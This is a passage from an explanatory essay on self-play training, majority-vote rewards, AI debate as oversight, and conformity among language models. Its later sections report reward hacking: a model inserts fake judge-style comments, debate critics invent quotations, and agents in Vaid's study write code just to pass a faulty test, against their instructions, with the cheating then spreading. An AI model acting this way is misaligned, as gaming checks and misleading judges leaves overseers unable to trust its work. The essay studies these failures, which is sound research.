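Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice positions.** KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but further training produced a new one that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. According to *Beyond the Board*, this fell to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Another adversary won with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
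- **An arms race.** The researchers alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. A newly trained one, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games at a moderate level of search.
- **A different kind of network.** They trained a professional-level program with another architecture, and ring attacks beat it as well.

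The third result makes self-play a likely cause, because a program is unlikely to explore unusual positions when its opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way. This is still a hypothesis because the researchers did not train a comparable program without self-play. Either way, KataGo did not inherit the weakness from people. Novices can learn to defend a ring of stones from a short explanation, whereas KataGo failed on new variations even after training on many examples.

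### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can play against itself in a board game, or it can write problems for itself to solve. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the second approach, with one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input. For example, the program might remove the negative numbers from a list and double the rest, and the input might be the list 3, −1, 4. A code executor runs the program and records the output, 6 and 8. The solver then has to predict the output from the program and the input. In other tasks, it has to find an input that gives a certain output, or work out the program from examples.

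In Absolute Zero, the solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate, s. It is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and 1 − s otherwise. The proposer therefore earns 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right a quarter of the time. This training raised the mathematics scores of a 7-billion-parameter coding model by about 15 percentage points on average, although all the practice problems were about programs.

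In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) instead used the rules of simple games to determine the reward. A 4-billion-parameter model trained by playing a small version of poker against itself improved on mathematics and general reasoning tests, and it improved more than when trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. But without a correction for the difference in average reward between the two player roles, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

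*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes a method for training a model to recover from mistakes in its own reasoning. The method starts from problems that the model reliably solves. Acting as a "polluter", the model replaces part of a correct solution with a misleading passage. Then, acting as the solver, it continues from that passage and tries to reach the known answer. The solver earns a reward for succeeding and the polluter for making it fail, so the misleading passages become harder to resist as the solver improves. This gives the model practice in situations that its own correct solutions would never lead to. But because the polluter is the same model, it may not produce the errors that would mislead it most, just as KataGo never tried to capture its own rings.

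Unlike AlphaGo Zero, all these methods start from a pretrained model. The "zero" in *Absolute Zero* means that people wrote none of the problems, but the model still learned from human text. Starting from nothing would be much harder with language, because a model that produces random tokens will almost never write a working program, while two players who place stones at random will eventually finish a game of Go, and one of them will win. Human text therefore shapes both the problems the proposer generates and the solver's first attempts, and the starting model limits these methods as it does RLVR.

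The executor also corrects only errors that affect a program's output. It would penalise a solver that misread a loop, but it cannot check whether people use only 10% of their brains.

### When the model's own vote is the reward

Some methods treat the model's most common answer as correct when no program can check the answers. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and, without an answer key, rewarded those that agreed with the majority.

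This can entrench a common error. Suppose the model gives the popular wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. The chance that at least three of five samples are right is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

so the majority is right only 16% of the time. More samples make it worse. With 25, the majority is right about 2% of the time. This is the arithmetic of conformist copying, with the model's own samples in place of the neighbours.

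We can also work out what the reward would do. With five samples, a wrong answer agrees with the majority 92% of the time and a right answer only 35% of the time. If we use these figures as the rewards in the formula for ideal training, with β = 0.2, the odds of the error rise by a factor of

exp((0.916 − 0.348) / 0.2) ≈ 17

which raises the error rate from 70% to about 98%. A verifier with the correct answer would have lowered it to about 2%.

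The same reward helps on questions that the model usually gets right, so a higher average score can hide the damage. Suppose a test has 100 questions. The model is right 70% of the time on 80 of them, and 30% of the time on the other 20, where it shares a popular misconception. Its average score is 62%. Ideal training on its own votes would raise its accuracy to about 98% on the first group and lower it to about 2% on the second, and its average score would rise to 79%.

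Experiments have produced both improvement and collapse. TTRL more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy on 2024 AIME problems. Wrong answers to such problems tend to be scattered, which helps the right answer get the most votes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) also found early gains from majority rewards, comparable to those from known answers. With longer training, however, the model learned to give the same wrong answers consistently, and its accuracy collapsed.

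*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines majority votes with self-play. One copy of a model writes questions and is rewarded most when the other copy's answers are about evenly split. The second copy then trains on its own majority answers. A 4-billion-parameter model improved by about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the questions became harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The method favors questions on which the model is unsure, where its majority vote is least reliable.

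Training on votes also cannot correct an error once the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because a group of identical answers gives GRPO no training signal.

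## Do models that debate correct shared errors or spread them?

A model trained on its own majority vote gets no reward for pointing out that the majority is wrong. A debate can provide that reward, because one participant gains by exposing another's mistake.

Researchers use "debate" for two procedures. In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or another model picks the winner. In group discussion, often called multi-agent debate, several models read one another's answers and revise their own until they agree or run out of rounds.

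### A contest before a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judged debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides who wins, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

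They illustrate the claim with prime numbers. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below a billion, and the judge cannot count them. The debater must also state how many lie below 500 million. If the total is false, the count for at least one half of the range must also be false, and the opponent points out which. The debaters keep halving the disputed range, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

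Most real questions do not divide so neatly. A long argument may contain an error that neither debater can locate, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that the original proposal treated a failure to refute an argument as reliable evidence for it. That evidence is worthless when the argument has a flaw the opponent cannot find.

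When the debate stops, the judge has to accept or reject a claim without further help, so the judge's own biases affect the decision. Suppose a judge gives a popular but false claim a 70% probability and the true claim 30%. By Bayes' rule, the judge will end up favouring the true claim only if the arguments are more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to come up when that claim is true as when the popular one is. If both sides sound equally convincing, the judge still believes the false claim with 70% probability. A judge can also favour a side for speaking longer or going first, neither of which is evidence.

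### Questions about a text the judge cannot read

The first clear successes of debate with language models came from reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Each debater argued for one of two answers to a question about the story. They could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

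The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model arguing for an answer that is wrong half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making debaters more persuasive made the model judges more accurate, because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. Making consultants more persuasive had the opposite effect. The model judges strongly favored longer speeches and certain places in the speaking order, so the researchers showed them each debate in both orders and limited its length.

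These judges didn't know the story, which is different from starting with a false belief about it. The debaters supplied facts the judges lacked, and the quotation checker guaranteed that some of those facts were real.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the same kind of task to train debaters. An 8-billion-parameter model debated copies of itself, with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and training favoured speeches that made the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training, although nobody had told the debaters which answers were correct. The debaters also learned to quote about twice as much from the story.

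Refutation, the supposed strength of debate, hardly helped judges. Averaged over stages of training, they were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two speeches by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. One-round debates, which left no room for a reply, worked as well as two-round debates. Judges benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers side by side.

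### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge, to find out whether it helps without hidden information. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But where the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

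The results depended on which model judged. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro than without them, but Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself judged worse. When a model judges its own copies, the debaters probably know little that the judge doesn't.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on programming and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the Gemini pairing, a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions rose by 14 points.

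In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge did much less checking once a critic joined. Because a better critic and a judge who checked its claims always occurred together, five pairings cannot show which matters more. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

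*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

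Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

Debates did not consistently help model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false general belief. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right claim 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges may simply have been following their instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

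Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better when it supplies missing information than when it has to overturn a belief. Most of the models had probably already learned the relevant facts from their training text, but people did not know them, so the debate gave them new information.

### Training debaters to win over a biased judge

A bias that lowers a judge's accuracy by a few points in a test can do more damage in training, because the debaters have thousands of attempts to discover it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

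In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. It had learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's remarks. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of verdicts against the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A verifier with the correct answers would have brought it to 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

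The critic also exploited the judge's weaknesses. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critiques included invented quotations and false accusations in capital letters, which the judge often accepted. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable, even though the replies were aggressive too.

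In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not the solution was right. The critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions well when that was its only task. The 2018 claim is only that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and a stubborn or easily distracted judge can make refuting hard too.

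### What discussion adds to a vote

Group discussion has no judge, and the final answer usually comes from a vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote. They gave questions from seven tests to five copies of a model, then compared a vote on the first answers with votes after rounds of discussion.

| Model | One copy alone | Vote, no discussion | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
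|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Much of Qwen's gap comes from simple arithmetic, where the first vote was right 99% of the time but the vote after two rounds of discussion was right only 76% of the time. On some other tests, such as professional medicine, discussion did slightly better.

Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a model in which each copy keeps a tally for every possible answer. If the right answer has a tally of a out of a total of S, the copy gives that answer with probability p = a/S. After each round, it adds one to the tally of every answer it has seen, including its own. With N answers per round, and all copies equally likely to be right, about Np of them will be right on average. The expected new probability is

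(a + Np) / (S + N) = (pS + Np) / (S + N) = p

so discussion changes nothing on average. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

For example, suppose each of five copies starts with a tally of 3 for the truth and 7 for a popular error. If three copies happen to answer correctly in the first round, each copy's probability of giving the right answer next rises from 30% to 6/15, or 40%. If none do, it falls to 3/15, or 20%. Individual groups therefore drift toward the truth or the error, but the average over many groups stays at 30%.

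Voting among copies of a model cancels out mistakes that differ from copy to copy, but not a mistake that most copies share. Discussion cannot be expected to correct a shared mistake either, and it can make the vote less accurate on easier questions by making the copies' mistakes more alike.

The result assumes that the copies start with the same beliefs, that each copy sees all the others' answers, and that every answer counts equally, whatever the reasons behind it. The last assumption fails if good arguments make right answers more persuasive than wrong ones. The researchers simulated this by using the answer key to stop any copy from changing a correct answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% in ordinary discussion.

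They also tried a version that needs no answer key, in which copies sometimes adopt the majority's answer. This raised accuracy to about 76%, still slightly below the simple vote. The method works because the majority is usually right on these tests, but it would spread a misconception that most copies shared.

How a group reaches its decision also affects its results. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus improved them by 2.8% on tests of knowledge. It recommends that each model draft an answer before seeing the others, which keeps their approaches different for longer.

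### Giving up a right answer

The tally model treats right and wrong answers alike, but real groups can favour the wrong ones. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave some of them a true general belief and others a false one, and had them discuss a debate they had all read. A copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Requiring consensus made the panels less accurate.

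Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, with 18.7% and 25.8%. In panels of seven, diversity had a larger and statistically clear advantage. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. However, the diverse panels also had different assigned personalities, so we do not know how much the mixture of models contributed. Different models may still share an error if they learned it from similar text.

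In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often abandon a correct judgment when a unanimous group contradicts them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models. When a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned their own correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that required recalling a fact without options.

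*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models on nine tasks and found that larger and more accurate models conformed less to the majority, and that models conformed more on harder tasks. Models that could solve more than 70% of the questions alone followed a wrong majority about 10% of the time when they answered immediately and 5% when they reasoned first. People in Asch's experiments did so 32% of the time, although they were judging the lengths of lines, which is much easier than most of the tasks given to models.

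*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every leading model it tested. The models moved readily towards an answer close to their own but hardly at all towards a distant one. Ten other participants had little more influence than five, and often less. A group could therefore move a model far from its first answer in small steps.

Some of this conformity might come from instructions to be cooperative. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested that explanation by removing the prompt's description of the group's opinion and its request to fit in. Seeing the other agents' messages was still enough to make most dissenting agents conform. The share that conformed fell from 89.5% to 70.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but rose from 79.0% to 89.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

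A model that never changes its answer when others disagree also never accepts a correction. A model should change its answer because it is given good reasons, not because it is outnumbered, but most of these experiments show it only the other participants' answers, without their reasoning.

### How cheating spreads

Models can copy behavior as well as answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps). The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

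When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of each teammate's submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated, apparently because their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

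Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. When agents read a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record, 34% cheated, about five times the rate among agents working alone.

These results look closer to payoff-based selection (copying what succeeds) than to conformist copying (copying the majority). One cheater among six teammates led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, with no label on anyone's work. An "accepted" label made agents much more likely to copy the same code, but even without one, they could run the visible tests and see that the cheat passed where honest programs failed.

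In the sorting experiment with people, visible scores helped a better method spread because they measured what mattered, whereas here the same kind of copying spread a bad method because the test was wrong. Vaid prefers a social explanation, in which agents learn what the group tolerates from what is accepted, and cites research showing that people also break rules more often after seeing others do so. Both explanations may be right. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people in the same position would copy as readily.

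The effect also varied between models and situations. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold elsewhere, since an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. But the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

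In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The effect of a warning depended on its timing. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% cheated if it was marked "accepted".

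### What a debate has to bring in

An exchange between models is most likely to correct a shared error when it introduces information or a standard that the participants do not already share. Khan and colleagues' debaters had access to a story the judge had not read, and a program checked their quotations. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the successful critics could recognise mistakes that the judge missed. Copies of one model that only count one another's answers have neither advantage, so a shared misconception remains about as widespread after they discuss it.

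For the judge who gives a popular error a 70% probability, who the debaters are therefore matters less than whether one can produce something the judge can check. A model that has learned the truth from a minority of its sources could do this. If every debater has learned only the error, the one assigned to defend the truth has to make up a case, and the judge has little reason to change its answer.

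The outside standard also has to be right. Vaid's agents used an automatic check as their standard, and it caused a single cheat to become common practice across the team. Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, because agents cannot read those tests and write code just to satisfy them.
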